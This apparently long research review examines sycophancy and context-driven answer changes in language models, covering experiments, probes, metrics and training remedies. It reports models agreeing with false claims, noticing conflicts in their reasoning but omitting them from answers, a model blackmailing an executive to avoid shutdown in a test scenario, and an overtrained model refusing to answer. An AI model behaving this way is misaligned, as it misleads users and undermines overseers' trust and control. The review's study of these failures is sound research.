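Petrov and colleagues offer further evidence that the models were deferring to the user. When they asked Qwen3 4B to disprove the same false statements, it tried to in 97.7% of cases. They infer that the prompt determined which side the model took, rather than the model's own understanding. However, the figure counts attempts, not successful disproofs, and a model that could not tell whether a statement was true would also attempt whatever the user asked. The result therefore shows that the model follows instructions, but not that it had recognised the statements as false.

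Models can also accept a false statement that no user has endorsed. Petrov and colleagues edited some conversations so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem, and then asked for a proof. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B behaved much as before, but the weaker models' rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. This fits better with models too readily accepting whatever the context contains, including their own supposed words, than with deference to a user's opinion.

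*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* used automatically generated problems that contradict themselves. GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, gave sycophantic responses to 36.03% of them. Excluding problems beyond the model's ability raised the figure to 70.24%, so the model must have been less sycophantic on the excluded problems. This is the reverse of the pattern in BrokenMath, perhaps because the model failed in other ways on these harder problems. Further training on preferences made sycophantic failures more common, which supports the view that training for approval contributes to them.

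The written proofs sometimes contain what the model needs to reject the claim. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of university-level proofs, included a false statement in abstract algebra. According to the expert who marked the proof, OpenAI's o3-deep-research did all the work needed to show the statement was wrong, but did not notice and still asserted that it was correct.

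## Whether the model has changed its mind or only its answer

A model that gives a new answer after reading one-sided text may have changed its estimate of what is true. Or it may have complied, giving the answer that the text seems to call for or the user seems to want, while its estimate stayed the same. Or it may have continued a text in which the claim is assumed to be true, the way an actor answers questions in character. All three raise the flip rate equally.

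### A hard case for each

If a user asks for an answer "based only on the documents provided" and the documents are wrong, a model that repeats the error may only be following the instruction. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a sentence containing a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film, and varied only the instruction. The last three columns give the share of answers that repeated the wrong answer.

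| Model | Correct without the sentence | No instruction | "Based ONLY on" the document | Use your own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62% | 98% | about 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 99% | about 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 98% | about 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49% | 85% | about 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 40% | 96% | about 100% | 71% |

GPT-5.5 may have believed the sentence and still set it aside because it was told to. The instruction in the last column told the models to use their own knowledge, "not the document", and warned that the document might contain errors. Both instructions therefore mainly test compliance, and a better question would ask what is true, all things considered. Models also don't always set a document aside when told to. *Task Matters* (2025) found that they still used it when told to rely on their own knowledge. In Jeripity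 Venkata's test, DeepSeek followed the sentence on 77% of questions about obscure subjects and 39% about well-known ones, perhaps because it often had no answer of its own.

A model that has really changed its estimate can look as if it is only complying. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses false facts such as the actor Tom Hanks announcing his retirement in February 2026. A model whose training ended before then could reasonably come to think this likely. It should still say that the information came from the prompt, even though citing the prompt usually suggests that a model is only complying.

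Continuation is hardest to recognise when the model's own earlier replies assert the claim. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed scripted conversations to Google's Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part in them. In one, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers had trained a classifier to distinguish true answers from false ones using the model's internal states. As the conversation went on, the classifier's readings reversed for questions about the conversation's subject, so that false answers were classified as true, while its readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

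In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, which seems right, since an estimate of the truth should not reverse with every turn. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The readings from the chakra conversation are harder to interpret, because a model that had changed its estimate could also produce them.

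### Consequences, challenges and actions

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply Llama 3.3 70B held 24 false facts. They either described the fact in a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the context) or trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true. One false fact was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

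The model used most of the false facts in such tasks, whether they came from the prompt or from training. Using a claim to reach conclusions several steps away is therefore better evidence of belief than repeating it, but not proof, since people can also work out the consequences of a premise they reject.

Prompted and trained-in facts differed more when challenged. When Slocum and colleagues told the model to answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the fact for four turns, it often abandoned prompted facts but kept most trained-in ones. The exceptions were facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A version of Qwen3-32B trained on false facts held them about as firmly after up to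 1,200 tokens of reasoning.

But a challenge is also text in the context, so a compliant model may drop a claim for the same reason it adopted it. Models also abandon correct answers under pressure, as Llama did in the Belgrade example. A fair test would therefore challenge true facts in the same way and compare how often the model gives up each kind of claim.

Changing the audience, as Shapira and colleagues did with their private grader, tests only whether the model is complying to please the user. Actions can be more informative than answers. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, models' stated positions settled early while their actions kept changing. But an action is informative only if it depends on whether the model believes the claim. Sutradhar and Roger put a 27-billion-weight model in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. The model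 blackmailed the executive in 13 of 120 runs, and in 8 of 120 when its prompt included a statement that the situation was real. It may not have believed the statement, or it may have believed it and acted the same way. Choosing an oven temperature is a better test, because a model that believes the false fact should choose a different number.

### What an ordinary small model did

Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned models on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts. They put each document's fact in the prompt before it, to teach the models to treat any new fact placed there as their own knowledge. For comparison, they tested the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which is more relevant here.

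In one test with 80 false facts, the unmodified model went along with the false fact in 30% of its responses. About a quarter of those (8% of all responses) did not name the prompt as the source. In the main tests, which included practical tasks and indirect estimates, the model almost always named the prompt when it went along. This suggests that it was reasoning from a premise it had been given. Some questions also invited this, such as one that asked how many years separated two events "based on this account", where following the false fact was the correct response.

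After two rebuttals, the unmodified model still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, or 2 of 320. The other 318 include conversations in which the model rejected the fact as soon as the opening message asked whether it was accurate, so the model didn't give in during all of them. The fine-tuned model still asserted the fact in 47% of conversations, and in 55% after further training that penalised any mention of the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this further training could have taught the model to stop naming its source without changing how much it believed the fact.

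### Looking for signs of falsity inside the model

They also looked for signs that the model registered the facts as false, using the Jacobian lens. This tool comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, *h*. The lens estimates which words a given *h* makes the model more likely to write, now or later. To build it, researchers measure how small changes in *h* affect the final layer and average the results over many ordinary texts:

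J = average of (change in final state / change in *h*).

Multiplying a new *h* by the matrix J gives an approximate final state, which the model's usual output step converts into a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words expressed falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after the unmodified Qwen model read a fact, the average across the middle layers was 0.53 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. For the fine-tuned model, the average for false facts was only 0.013.

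The unmodified model's readings therefore differed between false and true facts. But this average covers all the false facts, including those the model went on to reject. Because the unmodified model often would not go along with the false facts, the researchers took readings during an answer by having it process answers written by the fine-tuned model. Signs of falsity in those readings resemble a reader's disagreement with someone else's essay. Neither measurement isolates the cases in which the unmodified model went along with a false fact. Compliance is still the more likely explanation, given how often the model mentioned the prompt, but a direct test would compare the readings before compliant answers with those before rejections.

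The lens also has limits of its own:

- It lists single words without showing how they relate, so "false" could refer to something other than the fact in the prompt. The researchers' word list also included "confusion", which might reflect surprise.
- It works best in the middle layers, roughly 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5 according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Even there, some of its output makes no sense to human readers.
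- Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large models and averaged over 1,000 prompts. Sutradhar and Roger applied the lens to a small model and used 24 short texts.
- As *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) points out, finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model uses it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) considers it unknown how the lens's output relates to a model's internal thoughts.

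Other tools give different results. Slocum and colleagues used a truth probe, a classifier much like the one in the chakra experiment, which labelled most prompted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained partly on implanted facts, could distinguish most of these falsehoods from genuine truths. The disagreement with the lens may come from the tool, the model or the prompt. Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing of 20 prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger usually supplied one sentence. Slocum and colleagues add that a model may represent an implanted fact differently without disbelieving it. Their stricter probe relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which would be consistent with the model treating the fact as a supposition.

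Truth probes can also fail on sycophancy. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to answers that Llama 3.3 70B had changed to match a user's. The AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on several kinds of falsehood, including sycophantic answers, did much better. So the model's internal states differed between sycophantic and honest answers, but the ordinary probes missed the difference. A probe's failure to flag an answer as false is therefore weak evidence that the user convinced the model.

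### Larger models often adopt errors silently

Qwen3-8B named its source, but recent larger models do not reliably do so. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B on multiple-choice questions that they normally answered correctly. Each question came with a document supporting a wrong answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict between the document and the model's existing knowledge, and the most common failure was to adopt the document's answer without comment.

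A model's silence about a conflict doesn't show that it believes what it read, either. Gemini and the two open models, DeepSeek and Qwen, mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanation to the user, so they sometimes noticed a problem and left it out. When Luo and colleagues gave the models practical tasks based on such documents, nearly all responses flagged the least plausible claims, but only about 25% flagged the most plausible. Many of Sutradhar and Roger's claims were blatantly false, which may be one reason their small model so readily disclosed its source.

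The practical tasks also tested how the models acted. A model that doubts a document should be less willing to turn it into an official leaflet than into private notes. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 complied less often when the stakes were high, while the other three showed little or no difference. This is some evidence that the first two doubted the documents, although they may be more cautious about official material in general.

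### Belief in a model whose weights stay fixed

If a belief is a state that guides answers and actions, a state computed from the context could be a belief for as long as the conversation lasts. A model could therefore change its mind during a conversation even though its weights do not change. Llama's return to Sarajevo in a new conversation does not show what its estimate was while the argument for Belgrade was still in its context.

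By that standard, a model believes a claim to the extent that it relies on the claim without being reminded of it, acts on it when mistakes would have serious consequences, and holds to it about as firmly as to other facts it is equally confident of when someone insists without evidence that it is false. The model should also give the claim up when it learns that the source was unreliable. A model that is only supposing the claim would pass some of these tests, but it should drop the claim as soon as someone asks what is actually true.

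Whether to call such a state a belief is partly a philosophical question. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) leaves that question open, but finds that highly capable models behave coherently enough for the beliefs attributed to them to predict their behaviour well. This was not always true of early models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) finds that larger models' answers about their beliefs pass consistency checks more often.

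Results from Qwen3-8B may not carry over to frontier models. A more capable model may know more that contradicts a false claim, but it may also adapt more fully to its context. The evidence on size is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues found larger reversals in Gemma 3 27B than in the 12B version, and little change in the 4B version. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, however, the fine-tuned 27B model usually kept naming the prompt as its source, while the fine-tuned 8B model often stopped. Outside researchers cannot apply the Jacobian lens to closed models because it requires access to their internal states.

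Most of these experiments also presented the false claim in a single sentence, prompt or document, so they do not show whether fifty documents would change a model's estimate when one only made it comply. Researchers could test this by varying the number of documents and, for each number, measuring the model's indirect estimates, its actions and its answer when asked what is actually true.

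## Reducing the effect without making a model stubborn

A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score on a test that contains only false suggestions, so such a test can't distinguish a remedy that improves a model's judgement from one that makes it stubborn.

Suppose two models each receive 100 bad pushes (arguments for a wrong answer when the model was right) and 100 good pushes (arguments for the right answer when the model was wrong).

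| | Gives in to bad pushes | Gives in to good pushes | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Model B | 10 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 102 of 200 |

Model A gives in far too often, but it still gains 30 correct answers. Model B responds almost the same way to good and bad pushes, so it ends up about as accurate as it began. A test with only the bad pushes would still rank Model B far ahead.

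Model B would be the better choice if more than about 61% of pushes were bad. A chatbot that propagandists target might face a share that high, but a coding assistant that mostly receives genuine error messages probably would not.

Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates how readily a model changes its answer from how well it tells good pushes from bad:

d′ = z(share of good pushes accepted) − z(share of bad pushes accepted).

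Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. Model A has a d′ of about 1.03 and Model B about 0.11. If a remedy only made Model A more reluctant, its d′ would stay roughly the same, so when it accepted 25% of bad pushes, it would accept about 64% of good ones. If it instead accepted 80% of good pushes at that same 25% rate, the remedy would have improved its judgement.

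### What a sound test needs

A test should classify a push as good or bad by its evidence, not by whether its claim is true. If every well-supported claim in the test is true and every unsupported one is false, a model can pass by relying on its memory and ignoring the evidence. The test therefore also needs well-supported false claims and unsupported true ones.

Good and bad pushes should match in wording, length and position, and should challenge answers in which the model is equally confident. Models are often less confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so they may accept more good pushes than bad ones without being able to tell which are better.

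A test of volume needs several more comparisons. In the table below, the question is where Franz Ferdinand was assassinated, and every version except the first adds the same amount of text.

| What the model receives before it answers again | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|
| The question again, with no push | Changes that happen by chance |
| Neutral text | The effect of length |
| Neutral text that mentions Belgrade without endorsing it | The effect of merely mentioning an answer |
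| One report that supports Belgrade, plus neutral text | The effect of the evidence |
| Ten copies or paraphrases of that report | The extra effect of repetition |
| Ten independent reports that support Belgrade | Whether the model responds to new evidence |

If researchers state in the prompt how reliable the reports are and which ones share an origin, they can also calculate the correct response. A report that is right 70% of the time should move the log-odds by ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. Ten copies of that report should move them by the same amount, and ten independent reports that agree should move them by about 8.5. A model that counts each copy as new evidence would react too strongly to the copies, while a stubborn model would react too weakly to the independent reports.

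### Comparing a model with a rational update

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, calculate a rational update from the model's own probabilities. They ask how likely an outcome X is, then how likely some piece of evidence E would be if X were true and if it were false. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model should assign to X after receiving the evidence:

P\*(X | E) = P(E | X) · P(X) / [P(E | X) · P(X) + P(E | not X) · (1 − P(X))].

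Suppose a model assigns X a probability of 40%, and assigns the evidence a probability of 60% if X is true and 30% if X is false. After seeing the evidence, it should assign X a probability of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18) ≈ 57%.

The researchers then ask for the model's actual estimate in three versions of the prompt. One contains only the evidence, another adds that a named person believes X, and the last adds that the user believes X. If the estimates are 60%, 65% and 75%, the user's extra influence over the other person is

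ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.48.

The model's error, its distance from the rational 57%, also grows from 3 to 18 percentage points when the user gives an opinion.

Atwell and colleagues applied this to moral judgements, cultural norms and predictions of how conversations would end. When asked directly for a probability, all six models moved further for the user than for the other person. The difference ranged from 0.07 in Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 in Llama 3.2 1B. This supports the view that users have some influence beyond the information they provide.

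The effect on error is harder to interpret. The user's opinion tended to increase the error when the model's estimate was already too high and reduce it when the estimate was too low. The increase follows arithmetically, because the researchers looked at cases where the opinion had raised the estimate. The rational answer is also calculated as if the opinion were worthless as evidence, which is reasonable for a bare opinion but not for an expert's. And because that answer is based on the model's own probabilities, the comparison tests consistency, so a model with badly mistaken assumptions could still do well.

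Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure how closely a model's support for a claim follows the user's apparent belief. They wrote 349 claims and had two language models generate about 32 prompts for each, some sympathetic to the claim and some sceptical. The same two models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each response seemed to assign to the claim. For every claim, the researchers fitted the line

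log-odds of the model's support = α + β · log-odds of the user's belief.

The intercept α allows for some claims being more plausible than others. The Pander Score is the average slope β across claims, multiplied by 100. At a score of 28, an increase in the user's confidence from 20% to 80% might raise the model's from about 40% to 60%. At a score of 70, the same increase might raise it from about 27% to 73%.

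The table gives results for six leading models as of August 2026. Users mostly asked questions in the conversational prompts, while in the instructional prompts they assigned tasks that took the claim for granted.

| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

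All 18 models scored higher on instructions. Some of this could have been ordinary compliance, since a model can write talking points for a debate without endorsing them. To reduce this problem, Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where accuracy clearly mattered, such as writing a doctor a report that justifies discharging a patient. A model can complete such a task and still correct the mistake in the request. When a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggeration.

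The ranking is more reliable than the scores. Changing the models that judged the responses never reversed a clear difference between two models' conversational scores. But every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. That difference is large given that the leading models score between 1 and 28, so Fable 5's score of 1 does not establish that users have no influence on it.

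The Pander Score also cannot detect stubbornness. The researchers removed prompts that contained new evidence, so the test never gives a model a good reason to change its answer, and they acknowledge that a rigid model could do well. BASIL is better at detecting stubbornness, because a model that ignored the evidence would usually be far from the rational answer. Neither measure tests the volume of input, since the Pander Score uses single messages and BASIL adds one opinion at a time.

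### Training to resist

An early remedy was to teach models that a user's opinion doesn't affect whether a claim is true. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned existing datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added a fictional professor who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained Google's PaLM models to give the correct answer either way.

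The models then matched the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions without a correct answer. The larger models also stopped agreeing with absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but the smallest began to agree with all of them. The researchers had to leave out claims that a model could not already judge, because otherwise it might have learned to respond to opinions at random. These models are long outdated, but later methods face the same difficulty of teaching a model to rely on knowledge it may not have.

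Consistency training avoids the need for correct answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first recorded a model's response to a plain question. They then added a user's preference for a wrong option and trained the model to give the original response anyway. In a second method, they trained the model's internal state *h* instead, by reducing

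average of ‖*h*(with the suggestion) − *h*₀(without it)‖²,

where *h*₀ is the state of the original model and the average covers all layers and the part of the text that the two prompts share at the end.

The table gives the share of new questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

| Model | Before | After training on responses | After training on internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
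| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Both methods helped the Gemma models considerably. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve, and training its internal states made no clear difference. Accuracy on questions without a suggestion changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points in any model.

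That last result shows that the models kept their knowledge, but not that they would still accept a correction. All the suggestions in this test were wrong. The training also rewards a model for answering as if the user had offered no opinion, so a model that learned this perfectly would ignore correct suggestions too.

The same idea might suit steering by volume better. Developers could pair a prompt containing one copy of a document with a prompt containing ten, and train the model to answer both alike. This would teach it to ignore the repetition without ignoring the document. They would also need to include examples where several independent sources justify changing the answer, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore independent reports too. This is only a proposal, since Irpan and colleagues tested only single suggestions.

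### Training to resist and accept

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that one-sided training can backfire. The researchers had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored higher if it was correct or led to more correct answers later in the discussion. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Some models learned only from cases where they should resist persuasion, some only from cases where they should accept it, and some from an equal mix.

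The results for Llama 3.1 70B are below. The first column comes from a separate test in which an opponent argued for false answers. The other columns come from a balanced test, in which half of the pushes were good.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Correct after a bad push | Correct after a good push | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
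| Resist only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only to resist produced the worst model on the balanced test, although it did best on the misinformation test alone. The model rarely accepted a correction, and in some training runs it refused to answer questions at all. Training a model both to resist misinformation and to accept corrections improved its responses to good and bad pushes. If the training had only made the model more or less willing to change its answer, its responses to one kind of push would have improved and its responses to the other would have got worse.

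Balanced training also made Llama much steadier when challenged with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The original model's accuracy fell from 73% to 40% after this challenge, while the balanced model's stayed at 73%.

The researchers examined when a smaller Llama model with balanced training switched answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time. Including how confident the other speaker sounded barely improved the prediction. Comparing plausibility works well for trivia, where the right answer often seems familiar once someone suggests it. It may work poorly for surprising news, where a model should sometimes accept an answer to which it had given a low probability.

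Atwell and colleagues instead trained one model, Llama 3.2 1B, for Bayesian consistency. One version learned from 600 of the model's most consistent estimates, and another learned to prefer the more consistent of two estimates. Both reduced the average error. In the first version, the gap between the user's influence on the model and another person's fell from 1.16 to 0.12, largely because the other person's influence rose from about zero to 0.66. The user's total influence fell only from 1.16 to 0.78, and it increased when the researchers sampled five estimates for each question. The second version reduced the user's total influence under both methods. A smaller gap therefore does not by itself show that a model has become harder to sway.

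### Changing the instructions or the input

Instructions take less effort than training, but they can have the same drawback. When Shapira and colleagues told models to be wary of the user's claims, the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources. Activation steering, which they tried on open models, had a similar side effect.

Instructions about the evidence may work better than instructions about the user. In Pradhan and Goley's workplace chats, asking for statistical checks made Claude Opus 4.5 discount impossible statistics far more than valid ones, although other models discounted both. Wan and colleagues placed warnings about deceptive intent before fabricated evidence, which reduced belief in false claims. To find out whether such warnings improve judgement, researchers would need to give the same warning system honest evidence and check how often it raises a false alarm.

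Other remedies change the model's input. Experiments run for other purposes suggest how well these might work, but did not test them as general remedies for steering by volume.

**Removing duplicate documents.** A system can easily find exact copies, and it can find close copies by comparing their wording. Deleting repeated false claims almost eliminated the error in the AI agents' discussion about scheduling meetings. But software that removes every document with a similar message would also discard independent confirmation. Discarding it caused large errors in Shao and colleagues' experiment. It might be safer to keep one copy and note the others, as in "nine more sites carry this agency report".

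**Retrieving opposing documents.** In GroupQA, models changed their answers less often when the input also included a document on the other side. But this risks false balance, because a search for disagreement will usually find some, even on settled questions. Suppose a claim has an 88% probability of being true, and a search would find an opposing document 80% of the time if the claim were true and 95% of the time if it were false. Finding one should lower the probability only to about 86%. A model that treated the document as an independent report with 70% accuracy would lower it to about 76%.

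**Asking again in a fresh context.** The Llama model that had wavered over Belgrade answered Sarajevo again in a new conversation. A fresh context removes the pressure, but it also removes any good evidence from the conversation, so a model that was wrong at first would be just as likely to return to its wrong answer. A compromise would be to start a new conversation that states each distinct argument once, without saying who made it. Kim and Khashabi tested something similar, a side-by-side comparison of two answers, and it hardly improved accuracy.

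### What developers measured and changed

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had put too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

A longer OpenAI post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each seemed beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This supports the approval account, but it is the company's own early assessment, and the post includes no experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI also found that memory of earlier conversations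 sometimes made sycophancy worse, which fits the large effect of memory profiles in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

The checks before release had failed for a similar reason, because they relied partly on users' approval, which is a poor safeguard against a model that has learned to seek it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The update did well on general tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results.

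OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, then restored the previous version. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a release, and to give more weight to testers' judgement and users' long-term satisfaction. Neither account gives a sycophancy rate from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how large the change was.

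By 2026, developers were reporting on sycophancy when they released models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic reports that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. Yet in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, Sonnet 5 followed users' suggestions far more often than any other Claude model tested. These findings can both be true because the experiment did not include Sonnet 4.6 and tested only factual suggestions.

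Anthropic also found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring these alongside sycophancy is useful because a model could otherwise seem to improve just by becoming more negative. But this only checks for overcorrection in tone, and a model could be pleasant while still refusing to accept a well-supported correction.

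## The argument that steerable reasoning is shallow

If repeating a false sentence can change a model's answer, one might conclude that the model was never reasoning. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Adding text that contains no new evidence changes models' answers.
2. Only reasons can change a reasoner's answers.
3. So reasoning does not determine models' answers.
4. So the reasoning that models display is a facade.

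Naphade comes closest to making the whole argument. Naphade argues that a model that reasoned about what documents mean would value independent sources, because they provide more information and verification than one source repeated. The models in GroupQA changed more answers in response to paraphrases than to independent sources, so Naphade calls them "heuristic aggregators" that rely on cues such as frequency and position.

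Other papers reach a similar conclusion without relying on the volume of input. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), Floridi, Morley and colleagues argue that a language model produces text from learned associations and only appears to infer explanations. A person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model that reads "smoke" predicts the word "fire" because the two words often occur together. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites evidence that small changes in formatting can greatly affect accuracy, and that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". It suggests that models may be retrieving responses from training when they appear to reason.

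### Three meanings of "shallow"

Calling a model's reasoning shallow can mean that it responds to surface cues, such as how often a name appears. It can also mean that the reasoning is idle, so the model would have given the same answer without it. Or it can mean that the reasoning is fragile, so small changes to the input make it fail. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes many failures of this last kind, which it treats as weaknesses in robustness. For example, earlier information disrupts models' recall of later updates much more than it disrupts people's.

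These faults can occur separately. Suppose a model would have answered Sarajevo, but it writes "nine of the ten pages say Belgrade" and answers Belgrade for that reason. Its reasoning relies on a surface cue but is not idle, because it changed the answer. If a model recalls that 7 × 8 = 56 and then writes out a derivation, the derivation is idle, even if no amount of added text would change the answer. A chess player who overlooks a checkmate because someone keeps talking has fragile reasoning, but it is still about the position on the board.

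Experiments on volume mainly show fragility. Step 3 is a claim about idleness, so it needs evidence of its own.

The main rival explanation is that models' reasoning is sensitive to framing, meaning that whether a model uses an ability it has depends on how someone presents the question. To show this, an experimenter has to present the same information in two ways and find that the model shows the ability in only one of them.

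### How far volume changes answers

The first premise is true of some models on some questions. Scripted pressure overturned nearly all of a small Llama model's correct answers, but very few of Gemma 4 31B's on another set of questions. Repetition had much less effect on the small models that Hu and Qu tested when the repeated option did not exist. In Wan and colleagues' tests, adding more pieces of poorly fabricated evidence had almost no effect.

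The effect also depends on whether the model's original answer was right. Feng and colleagues tested six models with two kinds of suggestion, with and without written reasoning. In 23 of the 24 comparisons, models adopted the suggested answer more often when their original answer had been wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, followed a user's suggestion 17% of the time when it had been right and 45% when it had been wrong. This pattern doesn't prove that the models weighed the suggestion, since they were probably less sure of their wrong answers.

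Five independent reports should move a model because they are evidence, so the premise needs experiments that add volume without adding evidence, through extra copies, paraphrases or bare insistence. The paraphrases in GroupQA are a weaker example than they seem, because they may have been better written than the web pages on the other side.

The label "heuristic aggregators" also understates what the GroupQA models could do. When their documents conflicted, they reported the conflict more than 89% of the time and correctly identified which side each document took more than 76% of the time. Identifying a document's side requires more than counting words. However, Naphade notes that accuracy on this task was especially low in very one-sided sets, which are the most relevant to context flooding.

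### Conformity and framing in people

The second premise is too strict, because people reason and are still influenced by things that are not reasons. The standard example is conformity. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked participants which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors posing as participants all gave the same wrong answer. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants answered wrongly in 36.8% of these trials. Without the group, people made mistakes less than 1% of the time, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. The average error rate in 44 close replications was 25%.

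Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern and found an error rate of 33%. Paying for correct answers lowered it to 25%. Participants also conformed to the group's political opinions, such as whether trade unions should have more power, 38% of the time.

Conformity is a less clear counterexample than it seems, because other people's answers are evidence. Suppose everyone sees the lines correctly 99% of the time and makes mistakes independently. If six people agree on an answer and the participant sees a different one, the evidence favors the six by a factor of at least 99⁵, or nearly ten billion, so the participant should go along with them. The best reason to resist is that six people are very unlikely to make the same mistake on an easy task unless something links their answers, such as a prank.

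An experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, suggests that people partly treat the group's answers as evidence. Paying participants for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones, where other people's answers were more useful. The experiment had only 90 participants, though, and other studies of payment have had conflicting results.

Asch interviewed the participants afterwards and found that the same wrong answer could have different causes. A few had come to see the wrong line as the match. Others doubted their own judgement, and still others knew the group was wrong but went along. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing public and private answers, much as Shapira and colleagues did with their private grader. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* warns that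 answering privately while everyone else answers aloud may itself affect the result.

Framing is a better counterexample, because both versions of a question can contain the same information. In Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, students chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. Of 152 students, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another 155 students read the same choice described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die.

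Another of their experiments shows an ability that people have but often do not use. They asked 150 students to make two choices together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

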